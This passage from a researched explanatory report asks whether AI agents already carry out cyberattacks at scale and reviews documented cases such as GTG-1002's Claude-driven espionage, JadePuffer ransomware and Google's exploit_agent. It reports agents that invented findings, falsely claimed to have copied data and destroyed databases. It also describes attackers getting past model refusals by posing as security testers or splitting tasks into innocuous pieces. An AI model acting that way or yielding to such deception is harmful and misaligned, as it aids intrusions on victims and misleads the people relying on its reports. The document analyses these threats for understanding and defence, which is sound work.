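# Are Criminals and States Already Using AI to Break Through Security at Scale?

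## What is the feared scenario, and what would count as its happening?

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. People have long done this by hand with the help of ordinary programs, and many attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work. The feared scenario is that someone gives an AI system a harmful aim, such as robbing banks or shutting down hospitals, and the system finds its own way past the security of many targets at once. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes this as software that scouts networks, finds weaknesses, writes the tools to exploit them and uses those tools, in repeated cycles and often with little human oversight.

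Well before today's systems existed, people were asking whether this had begun. In August 2018, the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2018) reported on DeepLocker, a demonstration in which IBM researchers altered a videoconferencing program to attack only when it detected its target's face. "This may have happened already," said the lead researcher, Marc Stoecklin, who expected to see it within two or three years.

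A good deal hangs on what "this" covers. In a survey of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. They also reported that nobody had yet described a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Cases since February have overtaken the finding about autonomous attacks, but at the time a reader who asked "is it already happening?" could have taken a yes from one sentence and a no from another a few lines below. The question has no single answer until someone splits it up. Four tests do most of the work:

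1. A person gave the AI a harmful aim.
2. The AI did attack work, and not only preparation.
3. The attack defeated a real security measure.
4. It happened at scale, meaning many targets, high speed or a low cost per target.

### The systems involved

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can write, program and follow instructions. It becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a goal and lets it act in repeated steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. For example, a plain language model can answer a question about trains to Leeds, while an agent can open the railway's website, find that the 9.15 is full and book the 9.45. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* also gives booking travel and reading email as everyday uses of agents.

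The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and tasks, and it may run many agents together. Many writers call it a "scaffold" or "framework". Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly used harnesses to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. A model's test score may therefore understate what an attacker can do with it.

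AI providers' safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring accounts and banning some of them. But a defender looking for a flaw to repair may type the same request as an attacker looking for a flaw to use, so a strict filter hinders both. Most safeguards also require the provider to see what users do. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, cannot monitor or cut off its use. Bengio and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs a capable open-weight model on private machines is outside any oversight.

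That limit also affects the public record. Most of what outsiders know about AI in cyberattacks comes from threat reports, in which AI providers, security companies and governments publicly describe attacks. Each report is based on what its publisher could observe, and an AI provider mainly observes its own customers.

### The stages of a break-in

A break-in on a computer network has the same stages as an office burglary: finding targets, getting in, moving through the network, and taking or damaging data. A burglar looks for buildings with old locks, climbs in through a badly shut window, takes the caretaker's keys, and goes from room to room until they find the safe. Then they empty it or set fire to the building.

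Professionals divide the sequence differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used four stages in its white paper *Common cyber attacks* (2016): survey, delivery, breach and "affect", which includes both moving through the network and the theft. The American research organisation MITRE lists 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. It calls moving from one machine to others in the same network "lateral movement", a common term in threat reports.

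An attacker may get in through a flaw in the software, through a feature that the software's maker intended for something else, or through a person's mistake, such as an easily guessed password. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers start using before the software's maker knows about it, so no repair exists yet. When the NCSC wrote, zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. But attackers seldom need them. According to the white paper, even capable attackers frequently turn first to tools that anyone can find on the internet, which work because so many organisations neglect basic security. An AI system could therefore do a great deal of harm without discovering anything new.

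A small intrusion becomes a large one when the attacker moves through the network. The first machine an attacker reaches is often of little interest in itself. An administrator's account is far more useful, since it lets the attacker map the network, take over more systems and sometimes switch off the monitoring. This stage also requires decisions that nobody can script in advance, because each network has its own layout and defences.

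### How much of the attack the AI carries out

Three grades are enough to describe how large a part AI plays in an attack. In an AI-assisted attack, people carry out the attack with help from AI, for example in writing code or messages. In a semi-autonomous attack, AI does part of the break-in itself while a person directs the main stages. In an autonomous attack, a person sets the aim and AI carries out the stages of the break-in without further direction. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* sorts published attacks into much the same three groups and has real cases in each.

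An autonomous attack, as defined above, still begins with a person who chose its aim. The word "autonomous" misleads people about this. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* disputes coverage that described one extortion attack as having "no human at the keyboard". Both descriptions can be true if a person started the attack and an agent did the technical work. Other writers use "autonomous" only for attacks that nobody wanted. SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organisation, repeats the label "fully autonomous attack" for an intrusion that no person directed or supervised. Such an intrusion fits none of the three grades, because no person chose its aim.

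Scholars of AI weapons use a similar definition. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that picks its targets from a set and chooses its own actions within limits a state has authorised in advance, without a human approving each engagement.

The grades are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ranks security tools on six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, by whether the AI plans, scans for weaknesses, exploits them and repairs them. On the "LLM-assisted" level (LLM stands for large language model), the AI only plans. On the "semi-automated" level, it also scans and exploits. On both of the top two levels, it does all four tasks, yet the paper treats only the highest as autonomous and, in mid-2025, called that level "aspirational". A list of the tasks an AI performed is evidently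 not enough to show whether an attack was autonomous. Readers also need to know how often a person stepped in, and threat reports are often vague about that.

### What passes each test

For this test, a person has a harmful aim if they want to enter, rob or damage systems without the owners' permission. Actions alone do not establish that aim, because companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems and report the weak points, and these testers do much the same things as criminals. The test concerns what the person wanted, so it does not matter whether they told the model the truth about their purpose. The person may be a soldier or a spy as well as a thief. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports from internal documents that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries.

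An attack that nobody asked for does not meet this test. It may be as alarming as a crime, but it is evidence about a different danger. AI companies have disclosed that their own models broke into other organisations during tests. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts doubt prosecutors could make a criminal case of it, partly because of the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models with the intent to hack.

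Attack work begins roughly when the attacker first interacts with the victim's system. It includes probing the system, getting in, moving around inside and carrying data out. Writing a malicious program or a deceptive email beforehand is preparation. This distinction excludes a large share of reported misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving around inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored well above average on the study's measure of risk. Anthropic chose accounts about which it knew enough to classify the activity, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general, though the gap is wide. Some cases are borderline because the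 AI contributes during the attack without directing it. For example, some experimental malicious programs contact an AI service while they run and have it write new code to evade antivirus software.

Under the third test, the security measure must have protected a real system. It could be a password, an up-to-date software patch or a monitoring team. Practice networks and hacking competitions provide evidence of ability, but they do not count because nobody was relying on the defences. A database that its owner left open to the internet does not count either, since there was nothing to defeat. Talking a language model out of its safeguards may be how an attack starts, but it does not count by itself because it leaves the victim's own defences in place.

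Scale is the easiest of the four to get wrong. Attackers were reaching enormous numbers of targets long before AI agents existed, and the NCSC's 2016 paper lists scanning "wide swathes of the Internet at random" among the common methods. Those attacks treat every target alike. The same paper says that a targeted attack, which is fitted to one organisation, could take months to prepare. People fear that AI will let attackers do both at once, with a tailored attack on each of thousands of victims. Human labour has limited such attacks, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck that full automation would remove. A harmless example suggests how many agents one person might run. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people were running some 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety each. Attempts and successes also need separate counts, because a program can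 attempt a million break-ins and succeed in very few.

Two invented cases show how an event can pass some tests and fail others:

- A thief has a language model write a malicious program, then breaks into three hundred well-protected clinics by hand and installs it.
- A thief tells an agent to break into fifty thousand company servers overnight, and every server keeps it out.

In the clinics case, the attackers have a harmful aim, defeat security and harm many victims, but the AI only does the preparatory work, so it is a large-scale AI-assisted attack. In the servers case, the aim is also harmful and the AI carries out the attack, faster than any human could, but it doesn't get past any defences. Neither case is the feared scenario, though a headline writer could fairly call either one a mass AI cyberattack.

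Guru and colleagues faced a related problem when designing their risk score. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. The researchers instead add three components: how threatening the person is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Their examples are a novice with no harmful intent who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program, and a criminal who has built working malware that nobody has yet seen in use. Both would score zero if the components were multiplied, so adding them helps people responsible for early warning notice such cases.

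The scenario has happened only if a single event passes all four tests. A harmful aim in one case, an agent's break-in in another and a mass scan in a third do not combine into an instance of it. Such partial cases do count when judging how close the scenario has come.

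## Have people given AI systems harmful aims?

People have given AI systems harmful aims many times, and of the four tests this is the one on which the public record leaves least doubt. The phrase "programming AI to do harm" may suggest someone building a malevolent machine from scratch. Hardly anyone on the public record has done that. Criminals and spies mostly take a model that already exists and give it a bad task. They do this in four main ways:

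- They use an ordinary commercial model, either under false pretences or through a stolen account.
- They put an agent in a freely available harness and give it a criminal task.
- They rent a "hacker chatbot" from other criminals, or run an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse less.
- They write a malicious program that sends requests to a language model while it runs.

These overlap, since a thief can run a free harness on a stolen account, but they leave different evidence. A provider has its customers' conversations, while a security company may have only a malicious program from a victim's computer.

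### Commercial models under false pretences

Much of the evidence concerns people who used a commercial chatbot and lied about what they wanted it for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes groups linked to China and Iran that did this with Google's Gemini. The China-linked group wanted help with a system it had already broken into. Gemini declined at first, but the group misrepresented its purpose and got useful information.

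An honest user may ask an AI system the same questions as an attacker, so the strongest evidence of a harmful aim links a conversation to an attack. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group sent deceptive emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The evidence is weaker for a second group, based in China, which used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. It later went after similar targets in Pakistan, but Google saw no direct attack on the people the group had researched.

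Another group based in China consulted Gemini several days a week for help with its code and other tasks. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that Google's policies forbid. Those requests still pass the first test because the group had a harmful aim, even though they produced no attack work.

Sharing information with a commercial model also has risks for the attacker. The Iranian group, often called MuddyWater, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these to disrupt the campaign.

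By early 2026, Google had identified state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using AI. Most used it for familiar tasks such as researching targets, translating, writing deceptive messages and fixing code. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen any such group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat, but it had seen many people with harmful aims use AI to work faster.

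Other attackers use somebody else's account, so they do not need to lie to the provider about who they are. Companies connect their software to a commercial model with an API key, which works like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner for its use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a trade in stolen keys. A thief can sell a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's name.

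In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, stole keys to AI services from organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a single French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. The activist then published a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

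A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold what it called cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Claude credentials for resale.

### GREYVIBE and the routine use of commercial AI

A group may also use commercial AI routinely in its work. WithSecure (2026), a Finnish security company, disclosed one such group on 28 May and named it GREYVIBE. The group has been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials, civilians and businesses since at least August 2025. In *GREYVIBE*, the company's researcher Hassan Nejad reports strong signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram AI.

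One of GREYVIBE's campaigns used websites for fictitious adult clubs in Ukraine. Members of the group posed as women on the messaging service Telegram, gained the victims' trust and directed them to the sites, which installed spyware on their phones or computers. The victims included Ukrainian combatants, and many were in the city of Kharkiv. Hassan Nejad found signs that AI had produced pictures for the sites and helped to build them. The group's malware and the commands its members sent to infected computers showed similar signs. People ran these attacks, so GREYVIBE counts as AI-assisted, but the commands suggest that the group used some AI during the attacks as well as to prepare them.

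WithSecure does not run any of these AI services, so it had to work from traces, such as marks the tools had left in images. It has only moderate confidence that AI helped write several of the programs the group uses to disguise its code. A provider's logs would be better evidence of whether it did. But WithSecure's evidence doesn't depend on an AI company's account of its own customers, so it is a useful check on the other reports.

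Hassan Nejad rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate, partly because it relies so heavily on language models. One of its main programs, which AI probably helped to write, had design flaws that let WithSecure watch some of the group's activity for an extended period. Still, AI seems to help the group work faster and cover gaps in its skills. It may also make the group harder to track, because investigators often recognise attackers by the code they reuse, and a group that can quickly rewrite its code with AI has less reason to reuse any.

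It is less clear whom GREYVIBE works for, and the evidence supports little more than calling the group "state-aligned". Its members speak Russian and keep Moscow working hours, and WithSecure has high confidence that their activities suit Russian state interests. But they also put cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines and gave early files names like "totallyunsus", which looks more like the work of criminals than of an intelligence service. Hassan Nejad leaves open whether the state employs them, gives them tasks or has combined them with its own staff.

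### Agents with a criminal task

With an agent, an attacker can hand over a whole task instead of asking for help with each piece. This no longer requires much engineering, because developers have published harnesses in which agents test a network's defences, and anyone can download them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that someone used an open-source harness in 2026 to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. It also explains that a common precaution, asking a person to approve the agent's actions, protects honest testers from accidents but does little against criminals, who will simply approve the attack.

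Anthropic found that several operations in its September 2026 report ran on public harnesses or versions derived from them. The French-speaking activist used one, and so did a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The criminal then targeted AI companies in a failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

Other attackers built their own systems. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic also described a Russian-speaking operator whose agents automated much of an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets. It considers this case consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The United States and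 Britain have linked that hacking operation to Russian intelligence, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026).

These instructions can be quite loose. Some of the criminals gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data from a broad set of targets, and let it work out the details of networks they did not understand themselves. People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, and were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing what the agents brought back and turning it into money.

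Public reports of this kind of use have multiplied within a year. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group noted growing interest in agents among criminals, states and activists, and had found one tool whose sellers claimed it could create agents. It had not yet seen such capabilities in real use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* had already described a Chinese state-sponsored group using agents. The two companies may have seen different things because they have different customers.

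Google's later findings are closer to Anthropic's. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI models. In September, the technology news site ITPro reported Google's account of a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems and ran a team of agents on them to steal login details. The criminal started with a simple request and a set of prepared instructions. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a general move from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one system Google found was attacking known software flaws without human input.

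### Hacker chatbots and altered models

Criminals also sell AI to one another. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, became the best-known chatbot of this kind. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) names several others, including FraudGPT, DarkGPT and GhostGPT, which offer help with malicious code, deceptive emails and scam websites. Citing an earlier survey of the underground market, the paper explains that some sellers pass their customers' requests to a public model and get round its safeguards, while others train and host a model without safeguards. Services with a specially trained model tend to cost more.

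The buyer may not know which of these they are paying for. The makers of Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malicious software by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox had no model of its own and ran on several commercial and other outside AI products, including Gemini. Because Xanthorox used Gemini, Google was able to disable the accounts and projects it had identified.

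So a Xanthorox customer was using much the same AI as everyone else, through a middleman. The case also suggests that counting hacker chatbots is a poor way to estimate how many independent criminal models exist. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that attackers struggle to develop their own models and depend on mature ones such as Gemini.

Advertisements for illicit AI tools are better evidence of demand than of what the tools can do. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group studied English- and Russian-language forums and found a maturing market whose sellers promised greater efficiency, much as ordinary software companies do. Many put advertisements in the free version and charged a subscription for extra features. Nearly every notable tool offered help with phishing, which means tricking people by message into giving up passwords or installing something harmful. Phishing is a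 harmful aim, but helping with it requires much less of an AI than breaking into networks by itself.

A criminal with an altered open-weight model would not have Xanthorox's weakness, but there is much less public evidence of such use. One possible reason is that these models were not good enough. Happe and colleagues note that, until recently, autonomous hacking agents needed the most capable commercial models, though newer research suggests that small models can achieve competitive results. The other possible reason is that nobody is in a position to see criminals using these models. Both reasons probably contribute, but a lack of reports can't show how much each does.

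### Malicious programs that call a language model

Ordinary malicious software, or malware, carries its instructions with it, and antivirus programs look for code that defenders already know. In 2025, analysts began to find malware that gets some of its instructions from a language model while it runs. These programs attracted much attention, but attackers had used only some of them in real operations.

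| Program | What the model supplies | Who was behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents and system information | APT28, a Russian state-backed group | In use against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Help in searching an infected computer for passwords and keys | Unknown | In use by attackers |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program's own code | Unknown, perhaps criminals | Experiment |
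| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches and starts further malware | Unknown, probably one person or a small group | Experiment |
| PromptLock | Code and messages for an extortion attack | University researchers | Research prototype |

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, identified APT28 using it against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim made pictures with it, it requested commands from Qwen, an open-weight model, ran them without any check and sent the results to the attackers. It reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, probably with stolen credentials.

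APT28 had a plainly harmful aim, and the model's commands ran on victims' machines, so LAMEHUG goes further than malware that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. The model's part was still small, because people had fixed the requests in advance and the model neither chose the victims nor decided what to do next. AI plays a similarly small part in QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' login details and then uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for more.

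Google also found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025, a program whose developer wanted Gemini to keep rewriting it so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to change every hour. But the developer had switched off the self-updating function in samples that Google examined, and the program could not yet break into a device or network. Its file names, the only clue to who made it, resembled those that criminals use to trick a wide range of people. Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved.

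HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first observed in September 2025, also sent requests to Gemini. A single submitter had uploaded all its samples to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, with small changes from one to the next. Google took this as a sign that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. It could not connect the program to any known attackers.

A malware sample can show what the program would do, but often not who wrote it or why. PromptLock is the clearest example. It was a prototype from New York University, but in August 2025 the security company ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as "Ransomware 3.0",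 a research project in which a language model surveys the computer, writes the code to steal and encrypt files, and writes a ransom note tailored to the victim.

PromptLock therefore fails the first test, because its makers did not intend to rob anyone. It did show that the design could work, and a criminal example followed less than a year later. Happe and colleagues list JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out in full.

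## Have AI agents carried out break-ins themselves?

AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems, but people still disagree about how much of the work the agents did themselves. Between November 2025 and November 2026, three companies each announced a first. Anthropic described a spying campaign that Claude had largely carried out. The cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that an agent had run from start to finish. Google described a system that found flaws in web software and exploited them without waiting for human approval. At most one of these can be the first AI-run cyberattack, so it matters what the people and the agents did in each case.

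### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations and spy on them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It published its findings in November. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

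The group built its own harness around Claude. A person entered a target, and the harness divided the attack into small jobs for a team of Claude agents. Each job looked like ordinary technical work on its own. The operators also disguised the attack by telling Claude that they worked for genuine security firms and were testing defences. The agents mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen login details on other machines. They sorted the data they reached by its value to a spy. They also kept written records throughout, so an operation could stop for days and resume, or pass from one operator to another. Anthropic also saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

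People intervened at a few fixed points. They chose the targets and approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in through it, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude takes two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator takes five to twenty minutes to review the results and decide what to steal.

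Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the attack. It bases this on the pattern and pace of activity, which at its peak reached thousands of requests, several per second. No person types that fast, so this is good evidence that Claude was acting on its own between approvals.

The percentage is a weaker guide to who was in control. The remaining 10 to 20% included every decision to break in, and people can direct an operation while doing very little of the work. Anthropic also couldn't see any work done without Claude. If the operators studied their targets elsewhere or checked stolen passwords by hand, its logs wouldn't show it, and the AI's true share would be lower than the estimate.

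Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, a modest result for so much activity, though it says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It supplied login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking also uses up the human labour that the agents were supposed to save.

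Still, the campaign went well beyond what Anthropic had seen a few months earlier. In a June 2025 case that the company called "vibe hacking", people directed the operation throughout, and the attacker started with access to the victims' internal networks, whereas GTG-1002 left its agents to gain that access themselves.

Outside researchers soon complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence. Reports on hacking groups commonly list "indicators of compromise", such as the network addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of its files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic's account lists none and names no victims, so readers can't check the number of targets, the link to China or the share of the work that the AI did.

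Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard security-testing tools that anyone can download and wrote little malware of its own, so it left few distinctive files to fingerprint. The best evidence is the record of the group's exchanges with Claude, which only Anthropic holds. The company wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some outsiders have presumably seen more than the public, but that does not help anyone else check the account.

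The complaint is a fair reason for caution, but not for thinking that Anthropic invented the campaign. An AI company does gain something by announcing that its product can do the work of a team of experienced hackers. But Anthropic also reported that its safeguards failed until the attack's persistence gave the group away, and that its model fed the spies false results. It would be odd to invent such failures to promote a product. The broad outline is probably right, though the 80 to 90% figure deserves less trust because nobody else can recalculate it.

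### JadePuffer and the database it could not give back

On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (2026), by Sysdig's director of threat research, Michael Clark, reported what the company judged to be the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack in which a language model drives every stage. Sysdig named whoever was behind it JadePuffer. The company does not provide the AI model, so it had no record of anyone's instructions, but it had the code that the agent sent to a machine the agent had taken over.

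The agent entered through a machine running Langflow, a popular program for building AI applications. The machine was open to the internet and had a known flaw for which a fix was already available. Once inside, the agent searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI and cloud services. It looked for other systems within reach, copied what it found and set the machine to keep contacting the attackers.

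The main target was a different server, which held a working database and a configuration service that stored the settings other programs depend on. The agent created its own administrator account there, encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It then began deleting whole databases, explaining in its code comments which were most worth destroying.

Clark gives several reasons for thinking that an agent did this. The attack code was full of plain-language notes explaining each action, which are common in AI-written code but seldom appear in code that people write in a hurry. The notes are weak evidence on their own, because a person could have asked a chatbot to write all the code beforehand. The way the agent handled its mistakes is much stronger evidence. When its new administrator account did not work, it sent a 15-line repair that fixed the actual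 cause 31 seconds after the failed login. Nobody could have written that repair before the failure, and hardly anyone could have diagnosed the problem and typed the answer in half a minute. The same thing happened at other points in the operation, which used more than 600 separate pieces of code.

The agent also read ordinary sentences on a target and acted on them in a way that made sense only if it had understood them. Clark calls this text "planted", which suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy, a computer that security companies leave exposed to watch attackers, though Clark does not call it one. If it was, that break-in is good evidence of what the agent could do but poor evidence that it could get past a real defence. The database server was in production, so the damage there harmed a real victim.

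Several objections followed, and they do different amounts of damage to the claim.

**A person was still involved.** HSToday correctly made this objection, but a person's involvement would count against calling the attack autonomous only if someone had also given the agent new directions during the attack. Sysdig can't completely rule this out because it couldn't see the agent's instructions or set-up. In the parts of the attack that Sysdig timed, a person would have had very little time to give new directions.

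**The agent may have been given the starting password.** It logged in to the database with the main administrator's password, but Sysdig never saw it find that password, and the password's origin is unknown. The operator may have bought it or stolen it earlier. This is the most serious of the objections because getting in is one of the stages of a break-in, and the agent may not have done that stage itself at the most important server. Either way, the agent carried out the later steps itself.

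The agent generated a random key to encrypt the settings, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so a victim who paid would have got nothing back. The agent also wrote in its notes that it had copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. Claude made much the same error when it invented findings in the espionage campaign, but here nobody seems to have been checking the agent's work.

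The payment address is the one that Bitcoin's technical documentation uses as a standard example, so it appears often in the text that language models learn from. It is also a live account that has received about 46 bitcoins, and someone has moved each deposit out immediately. Clark offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, or the operator may control the account and have given the agent its address. In the first case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger instead of the criminal, and the victim still could not have recovered the data.

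These mistakes made JadePuffer poor ransomware and left the victim worse off. If anything, they are slight evidence that the agent worked alone, since a person who was watching and wanted to be paid would probably have saved the key.

**The incident has only one source.** Brandefense (2026), a security firm that examined the claim in September and revised its analysis in October, stressed that the account came from a single vendor's research team, with no government agency or other independent authority behind it. Clark did publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic had left out, including network addresses, timings and extracts from the code, which gives other researchers something to test and makes the company's account stronger than it would be without evidence.

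Other security professionals accepted the story but doubted its importance. Within a week of Sysdig's announcement, the security company Expel published *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). Clark partly agrees, writing that none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated. The agent used years-old flaws and unchanged factory settings on servers that their owners should not have exposed to the internet.

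Clark still concludes that running ransomware no longer takes skill, only the money to run an agent, which costs close to nothing on a stolen account. The case doesn't fully support that. The agent did technical work that once took some expertise, and a novice could now hand that work over. But a ransomware business also has to restore the data and collect the payment, and the agent failed or may have failed at each of these. Sysdig has since reported that the same operator moved on to ransomware built to destroy AI models.

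### exploit_agent and the French websites

Google's case concerns how the attacker gets in, the part of a break-in where the evidence about JadePuffer is thinnest. On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a system it called "exploit_agent". *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system turned up on a staging server, a machine where attackers prepare their tools and store what they steal. The attackers had left the server exposed, and it also held data from victims.

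The system finds flaws by examining patches, the updates that fix them. When a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the previous one, work out what was wrong, and use the flaw against organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Human attackers have long done this, but it takes skill and time. According to Riley, exploit_agent watches popular web applications continuously and makes the comparison whenever a patch comes out. If it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in, and runs it without needing a person's approval. This is what Google means by having no "human in the loop". The work is spread over several language models, some from commercial providers and some hosted by the attackers, so no single AI company could have seen all of it or shut it down.

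Somebody had to install the harness and connect it to the models, with the help of a note in Russian on where to enter the keys to the AI services. The data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, a preference that presumably also came from a person. The researchers did not name a group or a government. As Otto (2026) points out in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the attribution to Russian speakers depends on the language of comments in the code. That is weak evidence of who wrote them and even weaker evidence of who used the system against French sites, because criminals borrow one another's tools.

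It is hard to tell how much exploit_agent did after getting in, and accounts of the case differ on this point. Otto describes an attack that AI ran "end-to-end", with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the Google analysts who wrote the report, was more specific in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), published by the Australian magazine Information Age. Vanderlee calls it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. That description doesn't cover what happened after the attacker gained access.

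Google did find tools on the server for the later stages, including scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder return to a website at will. Another script removed rival attackers' web shells. But a person could have run these scripts, so finding them beside an AI system does not establish that the AI used them. Similarly, the stolen data shows that someone stole from real victims, but not which victims the automatic system had reached or who took the data.

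Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the findings for Information Age, was more cautious. He said the system was built to turn a newly published repair into "an attempted break-in", with nobody directing the individual stages. The word "attempted" matters because language models produce many exploits that do not work. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, Otto reports, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, probably written by AI, and most did nothing. Vanderlee's statement is better evidence of whether exploit_agent got in anywhere, because Vanderlee had seen the server's contents and Costello was commenting from outside. It's reasonable to accept that the system gained access to some organisations, but how many, and how often it failed, is uncertain.

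The same Google report covers attackers who gave agents a smaller role. One intruder used the open-source harness Cairn inside an American aerospace organisation. Between late August and early October, another used an adapted version of the PentAGI harness to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Riley describes these harnesses as automating separate steps of an attack. They also left many traces when they ran without restrictions, which for now makes them easier to detect than a careful human intruder.

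Happe and colleagues attribute the break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance to someone using an open-source harness. This is a reported case of an agent being used against a government, but how autonomously the agent acted is unknown. The same harness can stop for a person's approval at every step or run unattended all night, and there is no account of how often the attacker stepped in.

### Which of them was first?

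The three announcements conflict mainly in their headlines. Set against the grades of AI involvement, they describe different things:

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
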